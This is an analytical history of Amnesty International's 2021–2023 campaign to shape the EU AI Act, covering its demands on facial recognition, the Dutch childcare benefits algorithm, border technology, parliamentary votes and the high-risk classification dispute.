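# Amnesty International's campaign to shape the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

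## The Commission's proposal and Amnesty's first demands, 2021

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, bans a few uses of the technology, sets requirements for others according to their risk, and places no new duties on most. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024. Between those dates, Amnesty International, a human rights organisation that then counted ten million people in its movement, campaigned for a longer list of bans. It wanted the EU to outlaw facial recognition used for mass surveillance, harmful AI in migration control, and discriminatory risk-scoring, which uses data about people to estimate how likely they are to commit fraud or a crime. It also wanted to stop the export of such systems.

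The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws such as the AI Act. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend the proposal and must agree on a single text. The two have equal standing, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the official summary of the file. Each normally settles its own position before all three institutions negotiate in closed meetings known as trilogues. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly across the EU once adopted, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* explains.

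Amnesty Tech, Amnesty's programme on technology and human rights, and the organisation's Brussels office did most of its work on the Act. Both worked alongside European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups that coordinated the wider civil-society campaign. Amnesty had observer status in the network, and its staff members Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva wrote *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* for EDRi's website under the label "EDRi observer".

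Campaigners were calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance before the Commission published its AI proposal. On 1 April 2021, 51 organisations wrote to Didier Reynders, the EU's justice commissioner, in a letter published as ARTICLE 19's *European Commission must ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021). EU data protection law already prohibited most processing of biometric data (data from faces, fingerprints and other bodily features), but the signatories argued that its exceptions had left the prohibition with little effect. Companies and public bodies claimed that people had consented, police forces relied on permissive national laws, and campaigners and individual complainants were left to stop them. When a draft of the proposal leaked later that month, 62 members of the European Parliament also asked the Commission for a ban, according to EDRi's *New AI law proposal calls out harms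 of biometric mass surveillance* (2021).

### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, published on 21 April 2021, sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Commission wanted to ban uses that posed an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems, such as software that scores exams or checks travel documents at a border, would stay legal, but their providers (the organisations that develop or sell them) would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Limited-risk systems would carry little more than a duty to tell people about them. Minimal-risk systems, which included spam filters, video games and the great majority of other software, would face no new rules.

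The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) proposed a short list of bans. Two covered systems that used subliminal techniques or exploited people's age or disability, but only where physical or psychological harm was likely. A third prohibited social scoring by public authorities or on their behalf, but not scoring by private companies for themselves. It applied to grading people's trustworthiness over time from their social behaviour or personality, if the score led to worse treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment out of proportion to what they had done.

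The fourth ban drew most of the argument. It concerned remote biometric identification (RBI), which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The Commission proposed to prohibit *live* RBI, where capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay, when police use it in publicly accessible spaces. Police could still use it where strictly necessary for any of three purposes:

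- to search for particular victims of crime, including missing children;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect in an offence on the EU's arrest-warrant list, if the maximum sentence was at least three years.

A judge or independent authority had to approve each use beforehand, or afterwards in an emergency. Member states could choose whether to allow the exceptions, and those that did had to write them into national law. The European Commission's *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, a set of slides, adds that two experts would confirm each match and that the system would log every search.

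The ban therefore covered only live remote biometric identification (RBI) by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. Retrospective RBI, run later on recordings, was classified as high-risk but not banned. For live RBI by shops, stadiums or other authorities, the Commission's slides refer to general data protection law, which prohibits it with exceptions. The 51 organisations had just described that arrangement as failing.

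### Amnesty's reaction and its letter to governments

Rasha Abdul Rahim, the director of Amnesty Tech, responded that week in Amnesty International's *Proposed legislation too weak to protect us from dangerous AI systems*. Abdul Rahim welcomed the ban on social scoring but objected that police could still run facial recognition on recorded footage, that the ban on live facial recognition did not cover private use, and that the draft allowed predictive policing (forecasting who will offend, or where) and the use of AI at borders. Abdul Rahim also pointed to research finding facial recognition much less accurate on Black and Brown faces, and argued that, because of racism in policing, the technology would be used against the same communities even if it were accurate. The second argument supports a ban more strongly, since better software would answer the first.

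Abdul Rahim said in the statement that the proposal let police use live facial recognition on people suspected of entering or living in a country irregularly. This was too broad. The arrest-warrant list includes facilitating unauthorised entry and residence, so helping others across a border could trigger the exception, but the list does not include entering or living in a country irregularly oneself.

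Amnesty's demands went well beyond anything under discussion in Brussels. Its Ban the Scan campaign called for states and companies to stop developing, selling, deploying and exporting facial recognition for identification. On 7 June 2021, Amnesty and more than 170 other organisations worldwide published an open letter calling for a ban on biometric surveillance.

The same month, Amnesty International (2021) made its case in a letter to EU governments, which would write the Council's position. The copy on the Swedish government's website is a template, with blanks for the addressee and the day.

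Amnesty first objected to the word "real-time". It argued that a ban on live use alone would in principle leave police free to use retrospective systems such as that of Clearview AI, a company with a large database of face photographs. But the European Commission, naming Clearview, listed comparison with social-media images as outside the AI proposal altogether and a matter for the data protection rules that bind police. On that reading, removing "real-time" would not have been enough to cover Clearview; the law's scope would also have had to change. The Hamburg data protection authority had already found Clearview's system illegal under EU law, which suggests that existing law could be applied to the company, at least where an authority chose to act.

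Amnesty's second argument applied to any exception, however narrow. To search for one missing child with live RBI, a police force needs cameras, matching software, a reference database and trained staff in place before the child goes missing. A legal exception therefore means building the system, and the law then controls only when someone may switch it on. Amnesty saw a serious risk of misuse in this and asked governments to delete all the exceptions.

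The Commission's answer was a set of safeguards: prior approval, limits on time and place, logs, and the freedom of any state to refuse the technology. How far these meet the objection depends on whether police forces that own such systems follow the rules, and Amnesty offered no evidence on that in the letter. But its claim about the infrastructure is hard to dispute, because the cameras stay up even when a judge refuses a request. Some lawyers still thought a complete ban on live RBI was the wrong remedy, including Gikay of Brunel Law School in London, who argued against one two years later in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*.

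Amnesty made two objections to emotion recognition, software that claims to infer feelings or intentions from a face, voice or body. It said the science was poor, citing a large 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues that found insufficient evidence that facial movements reveal emotions. It also said the practice was intrusive and likely to discriminate, and pointed to reports that Chinese authorities had tested such systems on Uyghurs in police stations. The Commission had classed emotion recognition as high-risk only when police or immigration authorities used it. Other users would only have to tell people that it was in use. Amnesty asked for a ban "in contexts where they cannot be used in line with human rights", but did not name the contexts. This request was weaker than its argument, because if the software does not work, it is hard to see where its use would be acceptable.

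The letter's third main complaint was that providers would mostly check their own systems. Outside bodies would examine only remote biometric identification and the safety components of products. Software that predicts crime, assesses visa applications or decides who is eligible for public benefits could go into use on its maker's assurance alone. Amnesty wanted third-party verification for every high-risk system, a mandatory human rights impact assessment, and an oversight body with access to training data and models. It also asked governments to extend the social-scoring ban to private companies. Finally, it criticised the proposed "sandboxes", supervised test schemes in which developers could reuse personal data collected for another purpose.

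### The Dutch childcare benefits case

In October 2021 Amnesty published *Xenophobic Machines*, its most detailed evidence for a ban on discriminatory risk-scoring. The report examines a model that the Dutch tax authorities had used since 2013 to check claims for childcare benefit. The Dutch state reimburses part of what parents pay for childcare, up to 96 per cent for low-income households. It pays in advance and works out the correct amount afterwards, so families may have to repay money.

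The model's builders compared past applications that had proved correct with others that had proved incorrect, and used several dozen risk factors. Each factor an application met added one or more points to its risk score, depending on the factor's weight. The model was self-learning, so it could change how it scored applications without a programmer rewriting it. The tax authorities automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who received no explanation of the score.

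One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Not being Dutch raised the score, so if two applications were otherwise identical, an official was more likely to review the one from the non-Dutch parent. Amnesty does not give the weight of this factor, and without it nobody can calculate how many families the model selected *because* of their nationality.

The authorities immediately suspended payments to the parents selected. Officials then asked for more evidence of entitlement and often refused to say what was missing. A missing signature on a childcare contract could be enough for them to stop the benefit and reclaim everything already paid, which easily came to tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled a fraudster had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent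 lost the right to repay in instalments. Poorer families received larger benefits and so crossed these thresholds more easily. Some lost their homes. Officials were under pressure to recover enough money to cover the cost of the fraud detection.

Nobody knows exactly how many people were harmed. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. Amnesty International says about 70,000 children were compensated. These figures cover the whole benefits scandal, which brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, so they don't show how many people the model flagged.

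The government disputed the charge of discrimination, telling Amnesty that checking for citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor and that the model processed no data on race or ethnicity. The first reply is weak, because asking whether someone is a Dutch citizen is asking about nationality, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority had already ruled in July 2020 that using this information in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The second reply is stronger, because the same authority did not regard nationality in general as a direct stand-in for ethnicity. Amnesty's finding of *racial* profiling therefore relies on its own reading of European court rulings that count common nationality among the marks of an ethnic group.

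Amnesty asked for a binding ban on using data about nationality or ethnicity, or proxies such as postcodes, in risk-scoring to find possible offenders or fraudsters. It wanted governments to keep "black box" systems, whose workings their users cannot see, out of high-risk uses such as detecting benefit fraud, and to bar self-learning algorithms from public decisions with serious effects. It also asked for a public register of algorithms, compulsory impact assessments, and compensation for the discrimination itself, which the Dutch compensation scheme did not cover.

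It also found a gap in EU data protection law, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision only if the decision is fully automated. Parents whose claims the model approved had that right, but parents whose claims it flagged did not, because a civil servant had looked at their files.

Amnesty's press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), treats this one case as grounds for a general prohibition. In the report, Amnesty is more careful and says it does not attribute all the harm to the model. The repayment rules, the €3,000 threshold and the refusal to explain were human policy, and would have ruined families however officials had selected those families. Some of the worst profiling also required no model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated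 all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

The case does establish that a public authority in an EU state ran a discriminatory model for years before a regulator confirmed the discrimination, and that human review at the end of the process did not protect anyone. This is a strong argument against relying on "human oversight" alone, and against self-assessment. Under the Commission's proposal, a tax authority that built such a model for its own use would have been its provider and would have assessed its own compliance.

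It cannot show how often risk-scoring discriminates, or whether it does so more than officials working by hand. It also doesn't settle the harder problem of proxies, because the offending variable here was explicit and banning it would have removed it. Other cases help a little. A Dutch court had stopped a different fraud-detection system, aimed at "problem neighbourhoods", in February 2020. In 2024 Amnesty reported on Danish welfare algorithms, one of which used nationality to look for people who had moved abroad while still claiming. According to Fortune (2024), 90 per cent of the cases it opened turned out not to be fraud. Without the rate for random or manual checks, though, that figure is weak evidence of whether the algorithm did worse than those checks. Campaigners also picked these cases because something had gone wrong in them.

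The Dutch state did not adopt the ban. Mark Rutte, then prime minister, had said in January 2021 that the government would exclude nationality "in principle", unless there was an objective justification for using it. In March 2024 Amnesty was still complaining that there were no effective and binding measures against ethnic profiling (NL Times, *Dutch government not eliminating risks of ethnic profiling*, 2024). This made an EU-level rule more valuable to Amnesty.

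### The joint statement of November 2021

On 30 November 2021 the EDRi coalition published a common programme for amending the Act. Ten organisations drafted it, including EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and PICUM, a network for the rights of undocumented migrants. Amnesty signed it but was not one of the drafters. This report uses a count of 114 signatories, which appears in the version from Amnesty's Brussels office, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, and in the text of the statement in Statewatch's *Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*. Statewatch's introduction gives 115, while EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) gives EDRi and 119 others. EDRi's longer list includes Human Rights Watch, which is missing from Statewatch's, so some groups probably joined late.

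The statement set nine goals:

1. Risk categories that the EU can update, including the list of bans.
2. Bans on all AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights.
3. Duties on deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems (the draft called them "users"), above all a fundamental rights impact assessment before use.
4. Public registration of each use of a high-risk system.
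5. Rights for affected people, including an explanation, a remedy and a route for organisations to complain.
6. Accessibility for people with disabilities.
7. Disclosure of energy use and emissions.
8. Technical standards confined to technical questions, so that industry-dominated bodies do not settle political ones.
9. An Act without large gaps, which meant properly funded enforcement and an end to the exemption for the EU's own large databases.

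Under the second goal, the coalition wanted the RBI ban to cover all users and both live and retrospective identification, with no exceptions. It wanted the ban to cover the sale of systems that buyers would foreseeably use in prohibited ways, and the social-scoring ban to include private companies. It also asked for new bans on emotion recognition, on "AI physiognomy", which infers character or beliefs from the body, and on using biometric data to sort people by protected characteristics or to sort people in public spaces. The coalition also wanted to ban predictive policing, as well as risk assessments in immigration enforcement that restrict the right to asylum or make procedures unfair.

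The coalition asked for a ban on emotion recognition without reference to context, which was a firmer demand than the one in Amnesty's June letter. It did not go as far as the export ban in Ban the Scan, asking instead that European providers meet the same requirements when their systems affect people abroad. In a footnote, the signatories allowed for such differences by describing the text as a baseline and stating that some of them had more extensive positions.

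It was also odd that the proposed bans did not clearly cover the Dutch case. The ban on predicting crime applied to police and criminal justice authorities, and a tax office checking childcare claims is not obviously either. The closest fit was the wider ban on social scoring, which the coalition wanted to extend to "harmful social profiling practices". If that ban did not cover it, a model like the Dutch one would have remained a legal, high-risk system, though with an impact assessment and a public entry in the register.

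The duties on deployers built on Amnesty's June letter, which had asked for impact assessments by governments and private entities, and for oversight before, during and after use. The Commission had placed most of the duties on providers, but the coalition argued that much of the danger comes from how an organisation uses a system, which the provider cannot fully assess in advance. National governments were already pushing for looser rules on RBI. The day before the coalition published its statement, Statewatch had revealed that interior ministries wanted to let private companies operate such systems on behalf of the police.

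## Migration, facial recognition and the votes in Parliament, 2022 to June 2023

National governments settled their position before Parliament did. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which ministers adopted on 6 December, gave police more freedom to use live RBI than the Commission had proposed. The Commission's exception for threats had covered an imminent danger to life or safety, or a terrorist attack. The Council dropped the word "imminent" and added threats to health and to critical infrastructure. Police could still look for suspects in offences on the EU's arrest-warrant list, and now also in other offences that a member state named, if those carried a maximum sentence of at least five years. Private firms could run the systems on behalf of the police, as interior ministries had wanted a year earlier. The Council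 was stricter on one point, requiring police who used a system in an emergency to request approval while it was still running and to switch it off at once if the judge refused.

The Council also excluded national security, defence and military purposes from the whole Act. AlgorithmWatch's *The Council's general approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions* argues that a government that invoked national security would escape every provision, including the ban on live RBI. Some exclusion of this kind was unavoidable, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. But police and intelligence services both work on terrorism and may use the same cameras, so a government could often choose whether to classify a use as policing or national security.

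Governments also removed crime analytics, the detection of deepfakes by police and the verification of travel documents from the list of high-risk systems. They exempted any listed system whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and so unlikely to put rights at significant risk. The Dutch tax authorities could have argued that their benefits model qualified, since a civil servant made the final decision, although the harm to families should have defeated that argument. But the Council also extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, as Amnesty had asked governments to do in June 2021.

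### The statement on people on the move

The EDRi coalition's 2021 programme dealt with migration in a few lines. In December 2022, more than 160 organisations, including Amnesty, and 29 individuals published a separate statement about "people on the move", their term for migrants, refugees and asylum seekers. Access Now, EDRi, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab, a research group at York University, drafted the statement, which appears in Statewatch's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*.

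The signatories wanted to ban risk assessment and profiling of people on the move, forecasting used to stop migration, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and remote biometric identification at borders and around detention facilities. They asked lawmakers to treat other border technology as high-risk, including the mobile fingerprint scanners officers use for identity checks and the drones and thermal cameras used to detect crossings.

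They also repeated the coalition's objection to exempting the EU's own large databases from the Act. These include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and ETIAS, which vets visitors who do not need a visa. The databases were to have room for more than 300 million records. The exemption would have left some of the largest border systems outside the Act, even if its list of high-risk border systems had been complete.

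### Callamard's letter of April 2023

Agnès Callamard, Amnesty's secretary general, asked Parliament for the four bans in Amnesty International's *Open letter to the rapporteurs on the EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2023), dated 26 April. The rapporteurs, the two members in charge of the bill, were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Callamard welcomed Parliament's readiness to classify more border systems as high-risk, but complained that it lacked the political will to prohibit any.

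Risk assessment and profiling systems compare what an authority knows about a traveller or applicant with a profile, and flag the people who fit it. The EU planned to run these checks on everyone who applied for a visa or a travel authorisation. Callamard called the systems "inherently discriminatory" because they profile people by nationality and ethnic background, and cited a British tool for sorting visa applications that the Home Office agreed to scrap in 2020 amid accusations of racism. The systems also threaten data protection, since an authority with no data on a passenger's religion can infer it from their dietary preferences. The letter also raises the right to liberty, citing an American tool configured to recommend immigration detention in every case, and a warning from the EU's Court of Justice that automated processing of airline passenger data could lead to binding decisions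 without proof that the person was a threat.

These cases are not enough to justify the word "inherently". The British tool is a single example, somebody chose the American tool's settings, and requiring officials to substantiate every flag would partly meet the court's concern. A better argument for Amnesty's position, which Callamard did not make, is that immigration law itself treats people differently by nationality. A border agency can therefore always offer a reason for using nationality, the variable that the Dutch regulator had found unlawful in the benefits model. This makes it much harder to remove discrimination by deleting a field from the database.

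Predictive systems estimate where and in what numbers people will try to cross a border. Callamard conceded that such forecasts can help member states prepare to receive and house people, but objected to using them to prevent arrivals. If a government learns where a group is heading and has a neighbouring state stop them, nobody in the group gets to apply for asylum. That threatens the right to asylum in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the rule against *refoulement*, which forbids states from returning people to a place where they face persecution or serious harm.

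Callamard's evidence on forecasting was thin. She wrote that the EU "already uses" AI for it, but her footnote cites a 2021 feasibility study for a forecasting tool. Her letter supports the link to border violence with a submission by the Border Violence Monitoring Network on technology in illegal pushbacks from Croatia, which concerns what border forces do after they have found people.

The concession also makes the ban difficult to enforce, because the same forecast that 2,000 people will reach an island next week can go to the reception centre or to the coastguard. The law would therefore have to prohibit a purpose, and a regulator would have to find out what a government did with the forecast. To deal with this, the December statement had proposed banning forecasting used to block migration and classifying the rest as high-risk. That is workable in principle, but it relies on the authorities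 to declare which kind of forecasting they are doing.

**"Deception detectors"** are software that supposedly detects lies or suspicious intentions from a traveller's face or behaviour. The EU had funded a lie-detection project for borders, which the Commission presented as a research success in a 2018 feature. Callamard said such tools were "deployed at borders", but the feature does not establish that they were in routine use.

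The scientific case was stronger. Besides the 2019 review that Amnesty had already used in its letter to governments, Callamard cited a test that found racial bias in emotion-reading software, and a warning from the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights that expressions vary across cultures. A UN expert on disability had recommended a moratorium because the software may misread disabled people's faces, and the EU's data protection authorities had recommended a ban with very few exceptions. Callamard also cited Amnesty's "own research" on the flawed science, but the footnote leads only to the press release for the joint open letter of June 2021.

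Callamard named the rights to non-discrimination, privacy, liberty and a fair trial. An unreliable lie detector is particularly harmful at a border, because the officer has great power over the traveller and there is rarely an independent way to check an asylum seeker's account. The demand follows directly from the evidence here, since human oversight does little if the officer has nothing to compare the result with.

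The coalition's last demand was that Parliament extend its planned ban on live remote biometric identification to the EU's borders and the areas in and around detention facilities, and that the ban cover retrospective identification too. Parliament was discussing a ban for "publicly accessible spaces", which does not obviously include a detention centre or a closed border zone. The coalition feared that authorities would scan border areas to deter people from seeking asylum. Callamard cited privacy, non-discrimination and *refoulement*, and asked for a ban on exports.

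### A full ban or safeguards

Amnesty rejected any compromise on facial recognition. In a statement by Amnesty International (2023) on 14 June, Mher Hakobyan, its adviser on AI regulation, said, "There is no human rights compliant way to use remote biometric identification." Hakobyan added that no technical or other fix could change that, and that the only safeguard was a ban.

Amnesty drew its evidence on facial recognition largely from outside the EU. In her letter, Callamard cited the Ban the Scan campaign in New York to support the claim that the technology had facilitated mass and discriminatory surveillance, but gave no figures. On 13 June, Amnesty International (2023) said its research showed that facial recognition amplifies discriminatory policing, including stop-and-search practices that disproportionately affect Black and brown people.

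The same statement covered occupied East Jerusalem. Amnesty had identified cameras made by TKH Security, a Dutch company, in public spaces there and attached to police infrastructure. It said the cameras helped entrench Israel's control over Palestinians and what Amnesty calls a system of apartheid. *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported Amnesty's finding that Israeli authorities were using facial recognition on Palestinians in the area. The TKH finding establishes that European hardware was in place, but does not by itself show who sold the cameras to the police or whether they fed a facial recognition system. Amnesty also pointed to companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands that had sold surveillance equipment to major players in China's surveillance system.

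Supporters of limited police use of RBI pointed to missing children. AMBER Alert Europe, a foundation that works on missing children, told members of Parliament that more than 250,000 children are reported missing in the EU each year, and that 76 per cent of abducted children found dead had been murdered within three hours of disappearing. The foundation asked Parliament to restore the Commission's exception, and complained that the committees' text allowed RBI for crimes such as money laundering and corruption but not for saving a child. The complaint had merit because the only police use left in that text was retrospective and required a serious crime, and a child can be in danger without being the victim of one.

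The 76 per cent, however, refers only to abducted children who were killed, and AMBER Alert Europe did not say how many of the 250,000 were abducted. Nor did it give a case in which live facial recognition had found a child in time. The three-hour limit also supports Amnesty's 2021 argument that any exception requires building the whole system in advance.

Members of Parliament debated the point on 13 June, according to the transcript in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023). Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), repeated the three-hour figure and called the Commission's exceptions balanced. Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish EPP member, complained that opponents used China to silence a debate about specific exceptions under the European rule of law. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president,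 also favoured "strict guardrails" with exceptions for cases such as terrorism or missing children, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*.

Benifei had opened the debate by saying that nobody had proved any security benefit and that there was proof of the risks of abuse, discrimination and error. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Greens group, argued that the exceptions were not narrow, because courts are looking for thousands of people at any given time and police would always have a lawful reason to keep the cameras on. This is the best objection to court approval, because a judge can find each request justified and the city can still end up under constant surveillance. Breyer also said, without naming a source, that up to 99 per cent of alerts pointed to innocent people.

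Even accurate software can produce a figure that high. Suppose a system scans 100,000 faces at a station, ten of them belonging to wanted people. If it finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will produce about 100 false alerts and nine correct ones. The Commission answered that two experts would check each match, which should prevent most wrongful arrests, but the 99,990 people who were not wanted would still have had their faces scanned.

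That last fact supports Amnesty's general claim better than the research abroad does. The police in New York and the Israeli authorities in East Jerusalem do not operate under the EU's Charter, its data protection law for police or the approval procedure in the AI Act. Findings from those places are good evidence of what the technology makes possible and of how it adds to existing discrimination, but they cannot show that a German court would fail to control a two-hour search for a kidnapped child. To show that nobody can use the technology lawfully, Amnesty needed an argument that holds everywhere, not just examples of police abuse.

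There is an argument that no use of live RBI could comply with human rights law. Live RBI searches everyone who walks past in order to find one person, and the judge's order contains grounds for suspecting only that person. But human rights law permits interference with privacy where it is necessary and proportionate, so the claim implies that no emergency is serious enough to justify live RBI. Amnesty asserted this without arguing it through for the hard cases. The evidence supports a strong presumption against live RBI and doubt about whether exceptions stay narrow once the equipment exists, but a government could accept both points and still keep an exception for finding kidnapped children.

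### The votes of May and June 2023

The committees on the internal market and civil liberties voted on 11 May. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* reports 84 votes in favour, 7 against and 12 abstentions, while the European Parliament's official *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists 83 names in favour. In a separate vote, the committees passed the biometric ban, which the EPP opposed, by 58 to 10 with 36 abstentions.

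Four of the seven votes against the whole text came from The Left, the group whose demands were closest to Amnesty's. One of the four, Cornelia Ernst of Germany, later told Parliament that it should ban all facial recognition, live and retrospective, and that the group would not support rules that helped to perfect human rights violations at the EU's external borders. Amnesty reacted more mildly to the committee vote, welcoming the text as a strong signal for human rights and then listing what was missing.

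The week before the plenary vote, the EPP tabled amendments to bring back the Commission's three exceptions, for missing people, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes. The move was a surprise, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying*, because the group had already obtained court-approved retrospective RBI in the compromise. Andreas Schwab, a German EPP member, denied that the group was betraying anyone and said it had asked for separate votes on missing children and terrorism at the committee stage too.

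On 14 June Parliament rejected all of the EPP's exceptions. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023), in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, report that members backed the full ban by 335 votes to 235 and rejected, by 327 to 233, an EPP passage stating that the benefits could outweigh the risks in extraordinary circumstances. The exception for missing children came closer to passing. The Irish Times reports that 300 members voted against it and 268 in favour, so it would have passed if 17 members had changed sides. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) gives margins of 38 to 94 votes on the biometric questions, which does not quite match these counts. Parliament then adopted its whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

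Attempts to strengthen the text failed too. Members rejected amendments against "digital pushbacks" of people on the move and others for stricter fundamental rights impact assessments. A proposal to ban the behavioural surveillance that France was planning for the 2024 Olympics fell short by 27 votes. The French system would look for abandoned packages and dangerous crowding, and analyse people's gait and gestures without scanning their faces. The final position matched the committees' May text word for word.

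Amnesty got much of what it wanted. Parliament's ban on live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces had no exceptions and applied to companies and public bodies as well as the police. Members also voted to ban predictive policing and to ban emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. Parliament's official summary also lists bans on biometric systems that sort people by protected characteristics, including citizenship status, and on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV footage. The database ban targeted companies such as Clearview AI, whose methods the Commission had left to data protection law.

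Amnesty partly succeeded on retrospective RBI. Parliament banned it for everyone except the police, who could use it to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's approval. Hakobyan acknowledged these limits in May, but the exception allowed much of what Amnesty feared. Police with stored footage of a demonstration could still identify the people in it if a court accepted that one of them had committed a serious crime.

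On migration, Amnesty got little from the letter's list beyond the ban on emotion recognition at borders. Parliament did not prohibit profiling people on the move as security risks, or forecasting used to keep them out. It did add border systems for detecting, recognising and identifying people to the high-risk list, but the text weakened this protection by letting providers decide for themselves whether their systems posed a high risk. Hakobyan warned that this could reduce the Act to a "guidance document".

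According to EDRi, Tudorache maintained that the bans also protected people on the move, but EDRi doubted this. Under Parliament's text, a border guard could not use a lie detector on an asylum seeker but could use a risk score to decide whom to question. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now said in the group's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* that members had drawn "a thick line between the haves and the have nots". Parliament's negotiators first met the Council on the evening of the vote.

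## The closed negotiations and the December deal, July to December 2023

After the June vote, the campaign had to protect the bans Parliament had adopted while still asking for others it had rejected. The EDRi coalition did both in a joint statement, which Amnesty's Brussels office published as *EU Trilogues*. The Next Web (2023) covered it on 13 July, five days before the second trilogue. Amnesty had only signed the coalition's 2021 programme, but it was one of the 13 organisations that drafted this statement. The list of signatories has 150 entries, although two groups appear twice.

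Under accountability and redress, one of the statement's three headings, the coalition kept its 2021 demands for impact assessments, public registration and routes to complain. Deployers would have to publish their assessments, and organisations could complain without waiting for an individual victim. People would also have a right to information about "AI-assisted decisions", which would have closed the gap in data protection law that left the Dutch parents unprotected.

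On state surveillance, the coalition repeated its calls for complete bans on remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces, predictive policing and emotion recognition. It also repeated its calls for bans on profiling people on the move and on forecasting used to keep them out. It asked negotiators to reject the Council's national security exemption and to make police and migration authorities register their systems publicly. The bans on profiling and forecasting in migration had little chance by then, because trilogues exist to settle differences between the institutions and neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted these bans.

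Under the third heading, on industry lobbying, the coalition wanted clear duties for providers of general-purpose AI, so that the burden would not fall on smaller companies and users. It also wanted to remove an "additional layer" from the rules on what counts as high-risk.

### Who decides whether a system is high-risk

Under the Commission's proposal, a system was high-risk if its intended use, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits, was on a list in the law. The additional layer was a second test. Parliament's version limited the high-risk category to listed systems that posed a significant risk, while the Council's excluded those whose output was "purely accessory". In both versions, the provider would apply the test to its own product. A company selling software that ranks benefit claimants could therefore conclude that its product, though listed, posed no significant risk, and skip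 the duties for high-risk systems.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now warned in Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at* (2023) that a provider has every incentive to decide that the law does not apply to it. He thought Parliament's version was "much worse" than the Council's.

Amnesty and 117 other organisations attacked the layer again in Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, which BEUC's publication of the same title (2023) dates to 7 September. They argued that nobody would know for certain which systems were high-risk, that member states would interpret the test differently and so fragment the single market, and that unscrupulous developers would gain an advantage over careful ones. Their best argument was that an authority can correct a wrong self-assessment only if it has the staff to examine it, and that people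 have to live with the system's decisions in the meantime.

There is a case for some kind of filter, since a list of purposes can also cover trivial software, such as a program that checks whether a benefit claim has all its pages. Leufer doubted that anyone sold a listed system that was merely accessory. But even if such products exist, that doesn't justify letting the seller decide which ones they are.

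Parliament's legal service criticised the "high level of subjectivity left to companies" in an internal paper quoted by Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, an investigation that draws on more than 100 leaked documents. The leading members kept the filter anyway, according to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act*. Negotiators agreed on the classification mechanism on 24 October, according to a note by the Council of the EU.

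Amnesty had therefore lost this demand six weeks before the final round, to Parliament as much as to national governments. A text that the Council tabled in December, which Henning published in full in *The Member States' Wish List*, kept one safeguard. A provider that exempted its own system would have to register it in the EU database, which would at least give regulators a list of exemptions to check. But the public would not be able to see the entries for policing and migration.

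### The autumn letters

In mid-September Amnesty joined more than a hundred organisations and academics in signing European Civic Forum's *EU policymakers* (2023), a letter about AI in policing, migration and national security. The signatories argued that discrimination is so embedded in the data behind these systems that "all such systems will reinforce such outcomes". The letter's evidence of over-policing justifies strong suspicion, but not a claim about every possible system. More practically, the signatories asked that police and migration authorities have the same duty as everyone else to register high-risk uses.

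On 28 September Amnesty International issued its own release and returned to the Dutch benefits scandal. It quoted Batya Brown, a mother whom the tax authorities had falsely accused of fraud and told to repay hundreds of thousands of euros. Hakobyan asked for a ban on social scoring, profiling and risk assessment systems, whether they were used "to police recipients of welfare protection", to predict crime or to decide asylum claims. This demand covered the Dutch case, which the coalition's proposed bans of 2021 had not clearly done, but it came only after both institutions had settled on treating welfare systems as high-risk.

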